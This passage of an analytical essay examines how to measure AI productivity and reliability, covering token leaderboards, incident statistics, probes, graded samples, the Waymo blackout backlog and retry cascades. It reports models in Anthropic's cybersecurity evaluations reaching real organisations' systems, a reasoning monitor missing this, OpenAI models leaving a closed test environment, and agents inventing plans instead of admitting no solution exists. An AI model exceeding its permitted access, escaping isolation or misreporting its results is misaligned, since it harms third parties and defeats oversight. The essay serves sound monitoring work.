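Meta's leaderboard came down in April, soon after the press reported on it. Amazon shut down KiroRank in May, and Treadwell told staff, "Please don't use AI just for the sake of using AI." At Microsoft, each division has had a token budget since July, employees can see their own spending, and the default model is a cheaper one. In August, the head of its AI engineering division wrote that the company did not want to optimise for tokenmaxxing.

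Cost was an important reason for the change. Mint reports that Uber had spent its entire 2026 Claude Code budget by April. Uber's chief operating officer, Andrew Macdonald, said he couldn't yet connect higher token use with more useful features for customers. Budgets like Microsoft's discourage pointless tasks, but they could also tempt people to save tokens by skipping a test or an automated review.

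Amazon explained its reasons most fully. In guidelines published on 27 October, it called AI adoption rates, token consumption and counts of code changes and reviews "deeply flawed" when disconnected from results. Tom's Hardware's *Amazon tells engineers to stop ‘tokenmaxxing’ to look productive* notes that Amazon still wants managers to look at usage, carefully and alongside other indicators. For example, they can look at the teams that use AI most and least to see whether it helps them deliver. The guidelines call it "a finding, not a failing" if AI doesn't help with someone's work.

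Amazon's replacement metrics are closer to measuring results but still partly count activity. The Decoder's *Amazon kills internal AI leaderboard after employees gamed it with pointless tasks* reports that the company now tracks "normalized deployments", meaning AI-generated code that is useful. AWS looks at product launches and successful changes to live systems, according to Business Today's *Amazon says using more AI does not make engineers more productive*. Counting only successful changes is an improvement, as long as Amazon can tell which ones succeeded. GitHub's faulty merges in April would have counted as successes for several hours. A team can also raise its number of deployments by splitting one change into three.

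Shopify started a token leaderboard in 2025, the earliest that Gergely knows of, and later renamed it a "usage dashboard" to discourage competition. The head of engineering, Farhan Thawar, asks the biggest spenders what they are building. If someone's spending jumps within a day, Shopify can cut off their access until they confirm that the increase was deliberate. Thawar says this has caught runaway agents and revealed bugs in the company's infrastructure. He runs the system, so his assessment is not independent, but people are plausibly less likely to waste tokens if someone will ask about them.

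### Faros's data on output and incidents

Faros AI's *The Acceleration Whiplash* (2026) has data on whether software generally becomes less reliable as AI use rises, which the Amazon case alone can't show. The data cover 22,000 developers in more than 4,000 teams over about two years, and come from the systems that teams use to track tasks, store code and log incidents. For each team, Faros compared the two quarters in which the fewest developers used AI with the two in which the most did.

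| Measure | Change from low to high AI use |
|---|---|
| Tasks completed per developer | +33.7% |
| Pull requests merged per developer | +16.2% |
| Average size of a pull request | +51.3% |
| Bugs per developer | +54% |
| Bugs per pull request | +28.7% |
| Monthly incidents | +57.9% |
| Incidents per pull request | +242.7% |

Faros also found a 66.2% rise in completed "epics", which are large features that take a team weeks or months. Completed epics are better evidence of useful output than pull request counts, although they don't show whether customers wanted the features.

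#### The gap in the incident figures

The incident figures are inconsistent. If monthly incidents rose by 57.9% and merged pull requests by 16.2%, then incidents per pull request should have risen by about 36% (1.579 / 1.162 = 1.36). Faros reports a rise of 242.7% and doesn't explain the difference.

Faros counts merged pull requests per developer but incidents per month, so a team that lost developers could merge fewer pull requests in total even though each person merged more. But this is an implausible explanation for a rise of 242.7%, because the teams would have had to shrink by about 60%.

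The figures for monthly incidents and for incidents per pull request may also come from different sets of companies, because Faros published a measure if at least six companies had data for it.

The way Faros calculated the changes could also account for much of the gap. It worked out a percentage change for each team, and an average of such percentages can be far from the change in the total. Here is an invented example with two teams:

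| | Merged pull requests | Incidents | Change in incidents per pull request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team A | 100 → 180 (+80%) | 4 → 4 (no change) | −44% |
| Team B | 100 → 50 (−50%) | 1 → 3 (+200%) | +500% |
| Average of the two changes | +15% | +100% | +228% |
| Both teams combined | 200 → 230 (+15%) | 5 → 7 (+40%) | +22% |

The same seven incidents can be reported as a rise of 22% or 228%, depending on how the teams' results are combined. Team B dominates the average because it started with a single incident, so two more tripled its total. Most teams have few incidents, so large percentage changes are common. Faros removed outliers from its data, which should reduce the problem, but it doesn't say how it combined the teams' results.

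The published figures don't support Faros's interpretation of the 242.7%, that a merged pull request is now more than three times as likely to cause an incident. Its figures for bugs are more consistent with each other. Dividing the rise in bugs per developer by the rise in merged pull requests gives 33%, close to the 28.7% that Faros reports. A safer but still rough reading of the data is that failures per merged change rose by about a third.

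Pull requests also became 51.3% larger. If they contain 28.7% more bugs, bugs per changed line fell by about 15%. Faros says it plans to examine whether size explains the decline in quality. The answer would matter more to managers, who might solve much of the problem with smaller pull requests, than to customers, who encounter more bugs either way.

Faros sells software for monitoring and managing engineering work, and it recommends that companies improve at both. It published only measures with a statistically significant correlation to AI use. Any quality measure that stayed the same would be missing, so the overall picture may look worse than it is.

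#### Merges without review

Faros found that pull requests merged without review by either a person or an agent rose by 31.3%. It doesn't give the starting level or say whether the number of such merges rose or their share of all merges. If 10% of merges had no review before, the new share would be about 13% if the share rose by 31.3%, and about 11% if the number did.

Reviewers seem to have run out of spare capacity. The median time a pull request spent in review rose by 441.5%, and the median wait for a first review rose by 156.6%. A developer whose change has been waiting for days has a good reason to merge it without review if the system allows it. Some of these merges may be harmless, because a company can reasonably decide that small, low-risk changes don't need review.

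### Findings from DORA, CircleCI and Opsera

DORA, a research programme at Google Cloud, studies software delivery mainly through surveys. In the worldwide survey for its *State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025), conducted in June and July 2025, more than 80% of respondents said AI had made them more productive. The report estimates that, of two people with the same traits, environment and processes, the one who uses AI more will report higher personal effectiveness and better organisational performance, but also more instability in software delivery (quoted in RedMonk, 2025). In the previous year's survey, more AI use was associated with lower throughput and more instability. In 2025, it was associated with higher throughput, but still with more instability.

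Survey answers are less precise than system records, and people who like AI may overestimate how much it helps them. But enthusiasm is unlikely to make them report more failures, so the finding on instability is harder to dismiss than the one on productivity.

Faros and DORA disagree about which organisations are at risk. DORA's report (Google Cloud, 2025) argues that a higher volume of changes causes instability in organisations that lack strong automated testing and fast feedback. Faros says that companies with mature engineering practices saw the same decline as others, and suggests that surveys miss this because people notice problems late. Its findings don't include separate figures for the two groups, so the claim is hard to assess.

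Baolin and Harvey, in *Balancing AI tensions*, offer a possible reason for the longer reviews. They describe an analysis of 1,110 written comments from Google software engineers, collected in the third quarter of 2025. Engineers often used the time they saved writing code to check what the AI had written. An engineer can now generate a very large change quickly, but the reviewer still has to go through every line. The comments record what engineers noticed but don't measure how much time they gained or lost. Baolin and Harvey advise companies to stop treating output, such as lines of code accepted, as a measure of productivity.

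DORA published further work in 2026 on the financial return from AI. It predicts an early dip in productivity while people learn the tools, spend longer checking code and run into bottlenecks in testing and approval, according to @IT's *「生成AIは失敗だった？」* (2026). *The J-Curve Is Not a Waiting Game* (7ynk3r, 2026) reports that the share of changes that fail rises from 5% to 6% in DORA's model. The number of failures rises faster than that rate if the number of changes also grows. For example, a company that makes 1,000 changes a month with a 5% failure rate has 50 failures. With 16.2% more changes and a 6% failure rate, it has about 70, an increase of 39%.

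7ynk3r also attributes two figures to DORA, a 242% rise in incidents per pull request and a rise of nearly 60% in monthly incidents. These match Faros's figures and almost certainly come from the same data, so they aren't independent confirmation.

CircleCI, which sells tools for building and testing software automatically, analysed more than 28 million workflows (automated runs of tasks such as building and testing). According to daily.dev's summary, *5 key takeaways from the 2026 State of Software Delivery*, average throughput rose by 59% in a year, but most of the gain went to the top 5% of teams. For the median team, activity on feature branches (separate copies of the code for unfinished work) grew by only 15%.

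An average like this is a poor measure of a typical team's growth. If 95 of 100 equally active teams grow by 15% and the other five grow by almost 900%, the average is 59%. Some of the growth could also be repeated runs after failed tests.

Opsera (2026), which also sells software tools, disagrees with Faros about bugs but agrees that AI strains reviewers. In data on more than 250,000 developers, Opsera found that AI raises the share of tests that pass and reduces the number of bugs that reach customers. But AI-generated pull requests waited 4.6 times as long for review, and AI-generated code had 15–18% more security vulnerabilities per line than human-written code.

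### Whether AI use causes the failures

None of these data sets comes from an experiment that randomly assigned AI tools to some teams and not others. Faros compares each team with itself, which rules out permanent differences between teams as an explanation. But AI use grew over the two years, so the quarters with the most AI use are usually the later ones. Anything else that changed over that time, such as staff cuts, new products or better recording of incidents, could affect the comparison.

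Amazon, for example, cut roughly 14,000 corporate jobs in October 2025 and another 16,000 in January 2026, shortly before the March outages. Losing people who knew the systems could make outages more likely whether or not the remaining staff used AI. Deadlines could also be the underlying cause, since a team under pressure may both rely more on AI and take more risks.

Even if AI is responsible for the rise in incidents, the quality of its code may not be the main problem, because more changes tend to bring more incidents. In Faros's data, the 16.2% rise in merged pull requests could by itself explain more than a quarter of the rise in monthly incidents, and larger pull requests could explain more. Spotify's experience fits this view. InfoQ's *Spotify More Than Doubled Monthly Code Changes as AI Accelerated Development* (2026) reports that the company revised its testing, monitoring and ability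 to undo changes when AI helped to more than double the number of changes it merged each month.

It is also uncertain how far Faros's results apply to agents that work alone, because agents acting without a person starting the process opened fewer than 1% of the pull requests it studied. Faros expects far worse results when nobody supervises the work, but it can't test that prediction with this data.

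A controlled experiment on reliability would need about 8,150 changes made with AI, and as many made without it, to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the failure rate from 5% to 6% at the usual 5% significance level. It would need more if changes by the same team tend to fail together. An experiment that times a few dozen developers on set tasks can measure speed, but it is far too small to detect such a difference in production failures. Testing the effect of usage targets would be harder still, because researchers would have to compare companies, or large parts of one company, with and without a target.

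## Measuring results and spare capacity directly

Operators can go further than Amazon's replacements for token counts by measuring results and spare capacity directly. The five measures below all take more work than reading a counter.

| Measure | Formula | Best use | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goodput per distinct request | Correct, complete, timely results ÷ distinct requests | Seeing past retries and repeated attempts | Someone has to link the attempts and judge the answers |
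| Probe pass rate | Probes answered correctly and in time ÷ probes sent | Finding broad faults quickly | Covers only requests that resemble the probes |
| Delayed failure rate | Of tasks finished at least k days ago, the share that someone reversed, corrected or raised again within k days | Finding errors that first looked like successes | Arrives late and misses people who give up |
| Sampled error rate | Wrong answers in a random sample ÷ answers in the sample | Estimating how common ordinary errors are | Seldom includes a rare failure |
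| Spare capacity under a surge | Capacity − (surge factor × normal demand) | Learning in advance whether a system would cope | Depends on choosing the right surge |

### Results per distinct request

Goodput rises when more people use a service, even if each of them gets worse results. Dividing it by the number of distinct requests removes the effect of growth.

Suppose 1,000 people each ask an assistant one question. Some replies are slow or wrong, so people and their software try again, and the server handles 2,500 attempts. It returns a success code for 2,300 of them, but only 700 people get a correct answer in time. The success rate per attempt is 92%, while goodput per distinct request is 70%. Goodput fell to zero for new calls on the overloaded model servers described earlier, while the hardware ran near full capacity.

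A shared identifier can link a program's retries, but not a person's rephrasings of the same question. To link those, an operator can group messages by user and topic, but this risks counting two separate questions as one.

Incomplete results are easy to miscount as good ones. In *Evaluating Agentic AI in the Wild*, Pandey (2026) describes a live system whose user-profile service began timing out. The software filled the gaps with old or default values, which had the right format, so the logs recorded no failures. The system then approved some requests it should have refused. Pandey proposes labeling every tool reply as successful, partial or failed, and tracking the share of partial replies separately.

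### Probes with known answers

Probes avoid the problem of judging live answers, because the operator already knows the right one. They find widespread faults fast but are slow to find narrow ones. If a fault affects a share q of requests, and probes are as likely to hit it as any other request, the chance that at least one of n probes fails is:

1 − (1 − q)^n

An operator needs 59 probes for a 95% chance of detecting a fault that affects 5% of requests, which takes about an hour at one probe a minute. Detecting a fault that affects 0.1% of requests with the same probability takes about 3,000 probes, or two days at that rate.

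Choosing probes well helps more than sending many. GitHub's faulty merges of April 2026 took three and a half hours to discover. A probe that squash-merged two known changes as a group every ten minutes and compared the files with the expected result would probably have revealed them within ten minutes. Ordinary test merges would have passed, even if GitHub had run millions of them. To catch Claude Code's caching bug, a probe would have had to leave a session idle for over an hour.

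Some probes should have no solution. *AlphaEval* (2026), which tests agents on business tasks, includes procurement problems with conflicting constraints. When no solution existed, most agents invented a "best effort" plan instead of saying so. Agents also scored two to three times higher on tasks with quantifiable criteria than on those that need overall judgement. Probes are usually easy to check, so their pass rate probably overstates how well a system does on the rest of its work.

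An operator also has to confirm that the probes and checks fail when something is wrong. Wu's personal assistant had 67 checks that ran empty commands. Wu later introduced 16 faults on purpose, ten copied from past incidents and six aimed at suspected gaps. The checks caught all 16 only after Wu had added new checks in response to the first attempts.

### Delayed outcomes

Many errors become visible only when someone has to undo them, such as when a developer reverts a merge, a customer contacts support again about the same problem, or a manager overrules an automated decision. These events are good evidence because they take people much more effort than a thumbs-down rating.

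Growth in the number of tasks can make the reversal rate look lower than it is. Suppose people reverse 10% of an agent's tasks, always a week after completion. The agent finished 1,000 tasks last week and 2,000 this week. Dividing this week's 100 reversals by this week's 2,000 tasks gives 5%, half the true rate. Tracking each week's tasks separately, and leaving out any too recent to have a result, avoids this error.

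A user who contacts the system again may be satisfied or still stuck, so the operator has to count people who return with the same problem. Reversals can also fall because nobody is checking the work any more, so a low reversal rate is more reassuring when people are still reading the output.

The main problem is delay. Pandey describes a ranking system built to show relevant, useful content but trained on clicks. Clicks rose and the infrastructure looked healthy, while retention and the quality of users' sessions gradually declined. The operators took several weeks to notice, partly because different teams were responsible for the short-term and long-term figures.

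### Graded samples and the error of AI graders

Operators who want an estimate sooner can grade a random sample of recent answers. The estimate's precision depends on how many answers they grade and hardly at all on total traffic. If 2% of 2,000 sampled answers are wrong, the 95% margin of error is about 0.6 percentage points, whether the system produced 100,000 answers that day or 100 million.

The cost of grading can therefore stay the same as automated activity grows. People need 100 hours to grade 2,000 answers at three minutes each, and an AI grader is much faster. If grading an answer costs as much as producing it, grading all of a million answers doubles the total cost, but grading 2,000 of them adds only 0.2%.

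AI graders make mistakes, though. Wu cites research in which strong models agreed with human preferences on open-ended answers more than 80% of the time. That may be good enough to choose between two chatbots, but when few answers are wrong, a grader's false alarms can outnumber the real errors it catches. Suppose 2% of answers are wrong, and a grader catches 80% of the wrong ones but also flags 5% of the right ones. It flags 6.5% of all answers, and only about a quarter of those are wrong.

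If people regrade some of the answers, the operator can estimate both kinds of mistake and correct for them:

true error rate = (share flagged − f) / (s − f)

Here s is the share of wrong answers that the grader flags, and f is the share of right answers it flags. In the example, (0.065 − 0.05) / (0.80 − 0.05) gives 2%. The correction works only while s and f stay the same. If new agent traffic is unfamiliar to the grader and f increases from 5% to 6%, the corrected estimate rises to 3.3% even though the answers are no worse. People need to keep regrading a few hundred answers, especially after the model, the grader or the mix of traffic changes.

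The grader also has to see enough of the work to catch contradictions between sections, which grading paragraph by paragraph would miss. *AlphaEval* found financial reports in which each paragraph was plausible but two sections valued the same market differently, at $50 billion on one page and $80 billion two pages later.

### Rare failures and Anthropic's transcript review

Random sampling is a poor way to find a failure that happens once in tens of thousands of runs. Anthropic's 2026 review of its security tests gives figures for such a failure. The tests measure a model's ability to break into simulated computer systems. The simulations should have had no internet access, but a misconfiguration in an outside partner's test environment left a connection open. In a few runs, models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems.

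Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a July search of 141,006 runs in which a model could have had internet access. The search found three incidents across six runs, four of which belonged to the same incident. The earliest dated from April, and the two affected organisations that Anthropic had managed to contact had noticed nothing.

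Anthropic searched all of these runs instead of sampling them. If it had randomly sampled a fraction f of the runs, the chance of including at least one of the six would have been about 1 − (1 − f)^6.

| Runs sampled | Chance of including at least one of the six | Chance of including all three incidents |
|---|---|---|
| 1,410 (1%) | 6% | under 0.001% |
| 14,100 (10%) | 47% | 0.3% |
| 55,400 (39%) | 95% | 13% |
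| 137,400 (97%) | nearly 100% | 95% |

These figures assume that the grader detects every bad run it reads. If it detects only 80% of them, a 95% chance of finding at least one bad run requires about 69,000 runs.

A search of every listed run can still miss a failure if the list is incomplete. Anthropic reported in September that its July search had overlooked a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access. They contained a fourth incident, from January, which no sample of the original 141,006 runs could have included. It brought the total to seven runs.

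The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts of many kinds. The first stage looked for simple signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and escalated 9.2 million transcripts, or 1.9%. Claude reviewed those and found the four known incidents again but no others of similar or worse severity. If Claude had wrongly flagged one in a thousand of the escalated transcripts, people would have had to read about 9,200 false alarms.

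This is good evidence that no similar incident left obvious traces in those transcripts, but weaker evidence about unfamiliar failures, because Anthropic already knew what the four incidents looked like when it ran the scan. AI reviewers can also adopt a model's mistakes. Anthropic tested a newer monitor that reads a model's reasoning and found that it would have missed the most serious incident, because the reasoning repeatedly described the model's surroundings as simulated and the monitor treated this as true. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) also describes human reviewers who wrongly dismissed some automated warnings about flawed training environments.

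#### Checking isolation directly

Testing the isolation would have taken much less work. Before a run starts, the operator tries to reach the internet from inside the test environment, and the attempt should fail. This check takes seconds, requires no judgement about a model's reasoning and can prevent the harm. Anthropic believes that none of the four incidents would have occurred if the environments had been isolated as intended.

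It previously used an automated review of a sample of transcripts after most evaluations. It now asks partners to verify isolation before every evaluation of a pre-release model with reduced safeguards.

A connection test covers only the routes that someone thinks to try. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had left a closed test environment through a previously unknown flaw. That environment would probably have passed a simple connection test. Anthropic's new rules therefore also require partners to have the model try to escape under close supervision before the real runs, and to monitor those runs as they happen. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, has agreed to investigate the incidents, but most of what is known about them still comes from Anthropic.

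### Which metrics catch which failures

*Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) examines how often existing measurements miss failures in AI systems. A system has evaluation blindness when it is failing but all its operator's measurements look normal. Bajaj calls the blindness incidental if the available data could have revealed the failure but nobody had set up the right check. It is structural if no calculation on the available data could have revealed the failure, so the operator needs a new source of information, such as people's judgements of the answers.

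Bajaj classified 36 incidents from public records such as court documents and company reports. In 19 of them (53%), no alert went off, and people found the problem through an audit, a manual review or a complaint.

| Type of failure | Incidents | Silent | Median time to detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure | 4 | 0 | 2 hours |
| Connection between model and application | 10 | 4 | 48 hours |
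| Safety and compliance | 13 | 8 | 72 hours |
| Change in the model's behaviour | 4 | 2 | 120 hours |
| Evaluation and monitoring | 5 | 5 | 720 hours |

Standard monitoring detected infrastructure failures well, since they produce errors and delays, but it was worse at detecting changes in the content of answers. In March 2023, for example, developers using OpenAI's GPT-4 noticed that its behaviour had changed without an announced update. The change became known through forum posts about a week after it began. Running a fixed set of probes daily might have revealed it sooner.

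The 53% describes the incidents Bajaj categorised, not AI systems in general. Public records over-represent severe cases, and at least one incident, the British Post Office's Horizon scandal, involved conventional accounting software. Failures of evaluation are silent by Bajaj's definition, and excluding them lowers the figure to 14 of 31, or 45%. A second person independently put 20 incidents into the same categories as Bajaj, but this tested the categories, not the judgement of which failures were silent.

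The second person was Pandey, whose own study asks which metrics would reveal seven kinds of failure in agents. This table gives Pandey's verdict on accuracy and the proposed alternatives:

| Failure | Would accuracy reveal it? | Proposed measure |
|---|---|---|
| An early mistake carries through later steps | Partly | Confidence at each step |
| A tool returns old or partial data | No | Share of partial replies |
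| Outputs narrow to a few types | No | Variety of outputs |
| The same request gets different answers by different routes | No | Matching requests sent by each route |
| A right decision comes with a wrong explanation | No | Whether changing the stated reason changes the decision |
| The system takes shortcuts under load | Partly | Whether quality falls as delays rise |
| The system pursues a proxy instead of the real goal | No | Long-term outcomes |

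ROUGE and BERTScore, which measure how closely a text matches a reference answer, would reveal none of the seven. These verdicts are Pandey's judgements, not test results. Pandey also says the proposed framework catches all seven, although the experiments covered only four.

Bajaj cites one of those experiments as an example of evaluation blindness. Over five weekly windows, accuracy stayed between 0.86 and 0.88 while the variety of outputs fell from 20 categories per 100 outputs to 3. But the data were simulated, and Pandey held accuracy steady by design. The experiment illustrates that accuracy can stay high while variety falls, but it doesn't measure how often this happens. Pandey also describes, with few figures, a real recommendation system that became repetitive while its accuracy scores looked healthy. Its operators took one to two weeks to notice.

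The simulation also shows that entropy, one of the proposed replacements, can stay high while the number of output categories falls. Entropy measures how evenly outputs are spread across categories. It was 0.965 in the first window, with 20 categories, and 0.973 in the fourth, with only 8. The published figures fit a formula that normalizes by the number of categories still in use, so an even spread over 8 scores as well as an even spread over 20. Normalizing by the original 20 would give about 0.68 in the fourth window and 0.32 in the last.

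### Spare capacity and the San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's robotaxis are designed to treat dark signals as four-way stops, but they sometimes request confirmation from a person that it is safe to go, and wait for the answer. Waymo introduced these confirmations as a precaution when its service was much smaller. The company's *Autonomously navigating the real world* reports that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals on the day of the outage. It also acknowledges that a spike in confirmation requests created a backlog, which left some cars stopped and added to congestion.

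In a timeline it gave the state regulator in January, Waymo (2026) said its cars had no notable trouble in the first hours. At about 5 p.m., requests began to far exceed their usual number and answers slowed down. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) describes earlier problems. Firefighters arriving at the substation at 2:20 p.m. had to move a Waymo car out of the way, and emergency dispatchers began calling the company's hotline at around 3 p.m.

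| Official figure for 20 December | Value | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo cars in the affected area, noon to 11 p.m. | 829 | Waymo |
| Stops of two minutes or more | 1,593 | Waymo |
| Stops that ended with the car driving on by itself | over 96% | Waymo |
| Incidents reported to the city, 2 p.m. to midnight | 42 (6 a week earlier) | SFMTA |
| Dispatchers' calls to Waymo's hotline | 31, lasting 2 hours 36 minutes in total | SFMTA |
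| Longest time one dispatcher spent on the hotline | 53 minutes | SFMTA |
| Delay to one ambulance | 40 minutes | SFMTA |

People had to retrieve cars at least 63 times, according to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority. The 829 cars stopped over 1,500 times, about twice each on average, though SFCTA's summary of a hearing on 2 March 2026 describes these stops as over 1,500 stalled robotaxis.

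The 96% figure describes how stops ended, not how long they lasted. A car that moved off after two minutes counts the same as one that blocked a junction for half an hour. The stops added up to at least 53 hours. Waymo points out that some had nothing to do with dark signals, since heavy traffic and other drivers also stop cars, so dividing the stops by the 7,000 crossings would not give a failure rate.

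Waymo has not said how long its cars waited for confirmation, except that it took "longer than typical". At the hearing, its representatives declined to tell the city how long cars had blocked traffic. The hotline was a separate queue, so its times don't show how long the cars waited. The average hotline call lasted five minutes, which hides the 53 minutes that one dispatcher spent on the line.

#### How a queue gets out of hand

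Such a backlog can form quickly. Suppose remote staff can answer 80 requests a minute. On a normal day 20 arrive each minute, so the staff are busy a quarter of the time. In a blackout 100 arrive each minute, so the backlog grows by 20 a minute and reaches 600 after 30 minutes. By then, as on an overloaded server, throughput is at a record 80 answers a minute, but a new request waits 7.5 minutes.

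If a requests arrive each minute and staff can answer c, the wait after t minutes is:

wait = (a / c − 1) × t

In the example, the wait passes two minutes after only eight minutes. The operator has that long to add staff or reduce requests.

Ordinary days give little warning of a surge in requests. If cars asked for help independently of each other, an average of 20 requests a minute would usually vary between about 11 and 29, and 100 would practically never happen. But a blackout causes the same problem for hundreds of cars at once. Staff who can handle 80 requests a minute have room for 60 more on a normal day, but fall 20 short when demand rises fivefold.

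Waiting cars may also create more requests. Smith, who writes about the regulation of automated driving, notes in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that some robotaxis pictured that evening were blocking others. Smith speculates that poor methods of sorting and assigning requests could make delays grow faster than the staff shortage alone would, since staff might need to free a particular car first because several others are stuck behind it. Waymo has not released the data that would test this.

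The published staffing figures aren't enough to calculate spare capacity either. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that about 70 remote assistance staff were on duty worldwide at any time in February 2026 for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or one person for every 43 cars. The calculation would also require the time each answer takes and the number of requests from other cities.

#### Adding capacity or reducing demand

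In the invented queue, the operator could raise capacity to 100 answers a minute, or it could halve the requests to 50 a minute and leave the staff with spare capacity for 30 more. Waymo mainly took the second approach. It can now mark a region as blacked out, which gives the cars more context, so they request fewer confirmations. It has also added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals.

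Reducing requests is cheaper than keeping staff for rare emergencies, but it removes a human check just when conditions are unusual. Whether that is safe depends on how often staff used to tell a car not to go, which Waymo hasn't disclosed. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, wants the federal government to require backup remote operations for catastrophic failures, according to Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026).

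The hotline had already shown signs of strain during another emergency operation on 8 June 2025, when dispatchers made five calls totalling 38 minutes without getting an effective response. The Voice of San Francisco reports that at the March hearing, city supervisor Bilal Mahmood contrasted the wait of about 50 minutes in December with the 30 seconds he said the law requires. A capacity test can use a limit like this as a clear pass mark.

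#### Testing against a stated surge

A useful test specifies the size of the surge, how long it lasts and the longest acceptable wait. For example, an operator might require remote staff to answer every request within two minutes when requests arrive at five times the normal rate for half an hour. In the invented queue, the staff would fail this test at 80 answers a minute and pass at 94.

The test also has to measure whether the answers are right. Pandey describes a decision service that had to respond within 100 to 150 milliseconds. Under heavy load, it skipped some of its data gathering and switched to a simpler model. Response times and error rates stayed good while its decisions got worse. Sending probes during heavy load would reveal the drop in quality. Staff who hurry through a backlog may need the same check.

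San Francisco has asked regulators to require robotaxi companies to have emergency plans and test them in exercises, with requirements that increase with fleet size. Two months before the blackout, law professor Matthew Wansley and a co-author proposed mandatory emergency simulations, Smart Cities Dive reports. Such exercises take staff time and can't reproduce everything that happens in a real emergency, but they can measure how quickly a company answers its phone.

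These tests still depend on someone choosing the right emergency. *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (Campbell, 2026) reports that several Waymo cars caused traffic jams in the city in November 2026 when they couldn't get through flooded streets. A test based on dark traffic lights would not have covered this. Waymo paused its service during that storm. *Monday Morning Headlines* (Barmann, 2026) reports that it did so again at 4 a.m. on 23 November, before the next storms arrived.

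## Keeping alarms reliable when automated activity surges

A measurement protects people only if it sets off an alarm that someone acts on. A surge of automated work can hide a warning among hundreds of duplicates or lower a failure rate by adding easy successes. It can also prevent an alarm from going off by keeping a counter at a level defined as healthy.

### A retry cascade in a customer-service fleet

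Suppose a shop runs AI agents that answer questions about orders. A hundred customers write in each minute. For each customer, an agent makes ten lookups in the order system at once, and it needs all ten to succeed before it can answer correctly. If a lookup fails, the agent retries that lookup, up to six attempts in total.

In minute 1, part of the order system breaks, and the system starts refusing 20% of lookups. Retries add to its load, and by minute 7 it refuses 80%. Each refusal carries a success code and the text "please try again". An agent that runs out of attempts writes an answer anyway, so the fleet keeps sending 100 replies a minute.

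If the order system rejects a share p of attempts, each lookup takes an average of (1 − p⁶) / (1 − p) attempts, and the chance that all ten lookups eventually succeed is (1 − p⁶)^10. When p is 20%, retries hide the fault almost completely. At 40%, 96 customers in 100 still get a correct answer, but that number falls to 62 at 60% and to 5 at 80%.

The table shows what the shop's staff would see. Figures in bold are past the alarm threshold.

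| Minute | Dashboard: lookups, success codes | Retries as share of lookups | Lookups per customer | Test questions passed, of 10 | Lookups per correct answer | One-hour burn rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | none | over 10% | over 15 | under 8 | over 15 | over 14.4 |
| 0 | 1,010, 100% | 1% | 10.1 | 10 | 10.1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1,250, 100% | **20%** | 12.5 | 10 | 10.1 | 0 |
| 2 | 1,660, 100% | **40%** | **16.6** | 10 | 10.1 | 0 |
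| 3 | 1,969, 100% | **49%** | **19.7** | 9 | 12.5 | 0 |
| 4 | 2,383, 100% | **58%** | **23.8** | **6** | **17.3** | 0.1 |
| 5 | 2,941, 100% | **66%** | **29.4** | **3** | **23.2** | 0.3 |
| 6 | 3,288, 100% | **70%** | **32.9** | **1** | **38.4** | 1.0 |
| 7 | 3,689, 100% | **73%** | **36.9** | **0** | **101** | 2.1 |
| 8 | 3,689, 100% | **73%** | **36.9** | **0** | **235** | 3.6 |
| 15 | 3,689, 100% | **73%** | **36.9** | **0** | **738** | **14.7** |

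The last two columns run two minutes late because a separate program takes that long to compare each reply with the warehouse's records. The burn rate, explained below, assumes that no customer got a wrong answer in the hour before.

On the dashboard, the worst 15 minutes in the fleet's history look like record demand that was fully met. The alarms on retries and lookups per customer both go off while at least 96% of customers still get correct answers.

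Engineers developed most of these methods for ordinary web services, and the evidence for them is mainly those engineers' experience. That applies to counting by user, request labels, burn-rate alerts, separate monitoring paths and alert grouping. Researchers have tested a few related methods on AI systems, namely retry budgets, limits on active sessions, planted faults and putting one agent in charge of safety.

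### Counting customers and causes

By minute 8 the order system is handling 3,689 lookups a minute, but they come from 100 customers and one broken component. Unlike the number of lookups, the number of customers indicates how much harm the fault is doing, and the number of causes indicates how many repairs it needs.

Google addresses the bias towards heavy users with a measure called user-uptime, which Hauer and colleagues introduced. A user counts as "up" after a successful request and "down" after a failed one, until a later request has the opposite result. User-uptime is the share of all users' combined time that was up. A program that retries a failing request a thousand times a minute therefore counts as one user who is down. In an example by Mukherji, a reliability engineer at Pinterest, two of a user's three requests succeed, a success ratio of 66.7%, but the user is up for only a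 quarter of the time.

The drawback is that the operator has to keep a history for each user and decide what counts as one user. A business account may represent a thousand people, and one attacker may use hundreds of thousands of addresses, as in GitHub's outage of 27 April.

Counting causes also requires every retry to carry an identifier. Without one, the 3,689 lookups in minute 8 look like 369 customers making ten lookups each, which is the healthy rate. Rao and colleagues found that identifiers for agents are not yet standardised. They also cite the privacy risk that the timestamps and activity attached to an identifier may be enough to work out who the user is, even if the identifier itself reveals nothing about them.

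### Separate rates for people, agents and retries

An overall failure rate can drop while people's requests fail more often, if automated traffic grows fast enough. Tracking separate failure rates for people and automated traffic makes this visible, but someone has to label the requests first. Slides from a 2018 USENIX conference suggest recording which program sent each request, which feature triggered it, how serious a failure would be, and whether it is a first attempt or a retry.

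Google's *Handling Overload* describes a working system in which each request carries a counter that starts at 0 and rises with every retry. Each server keeps a tally of recent counter values and checks it when it has to refuse a request. If many recent requests were retries, other servers are probably overloaded too, so the server returns an error that means "don't retry".

Google also labels every request with one of four levels of importance. The highest is for requests whose failure would seriously and visibly affect users, and the lowest is for requests that can be allowed to fail often. A request that triggers further requests passes its level on to them, so servers deep in the system can drop the least important ones first. Agents may strain this scheme, because a looping agent produces thousands of top-priority requests if everything it does for a waiting customer inherits the customer's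 level. An operator would also need the retry label to reject the looping requests while still serving the customer.

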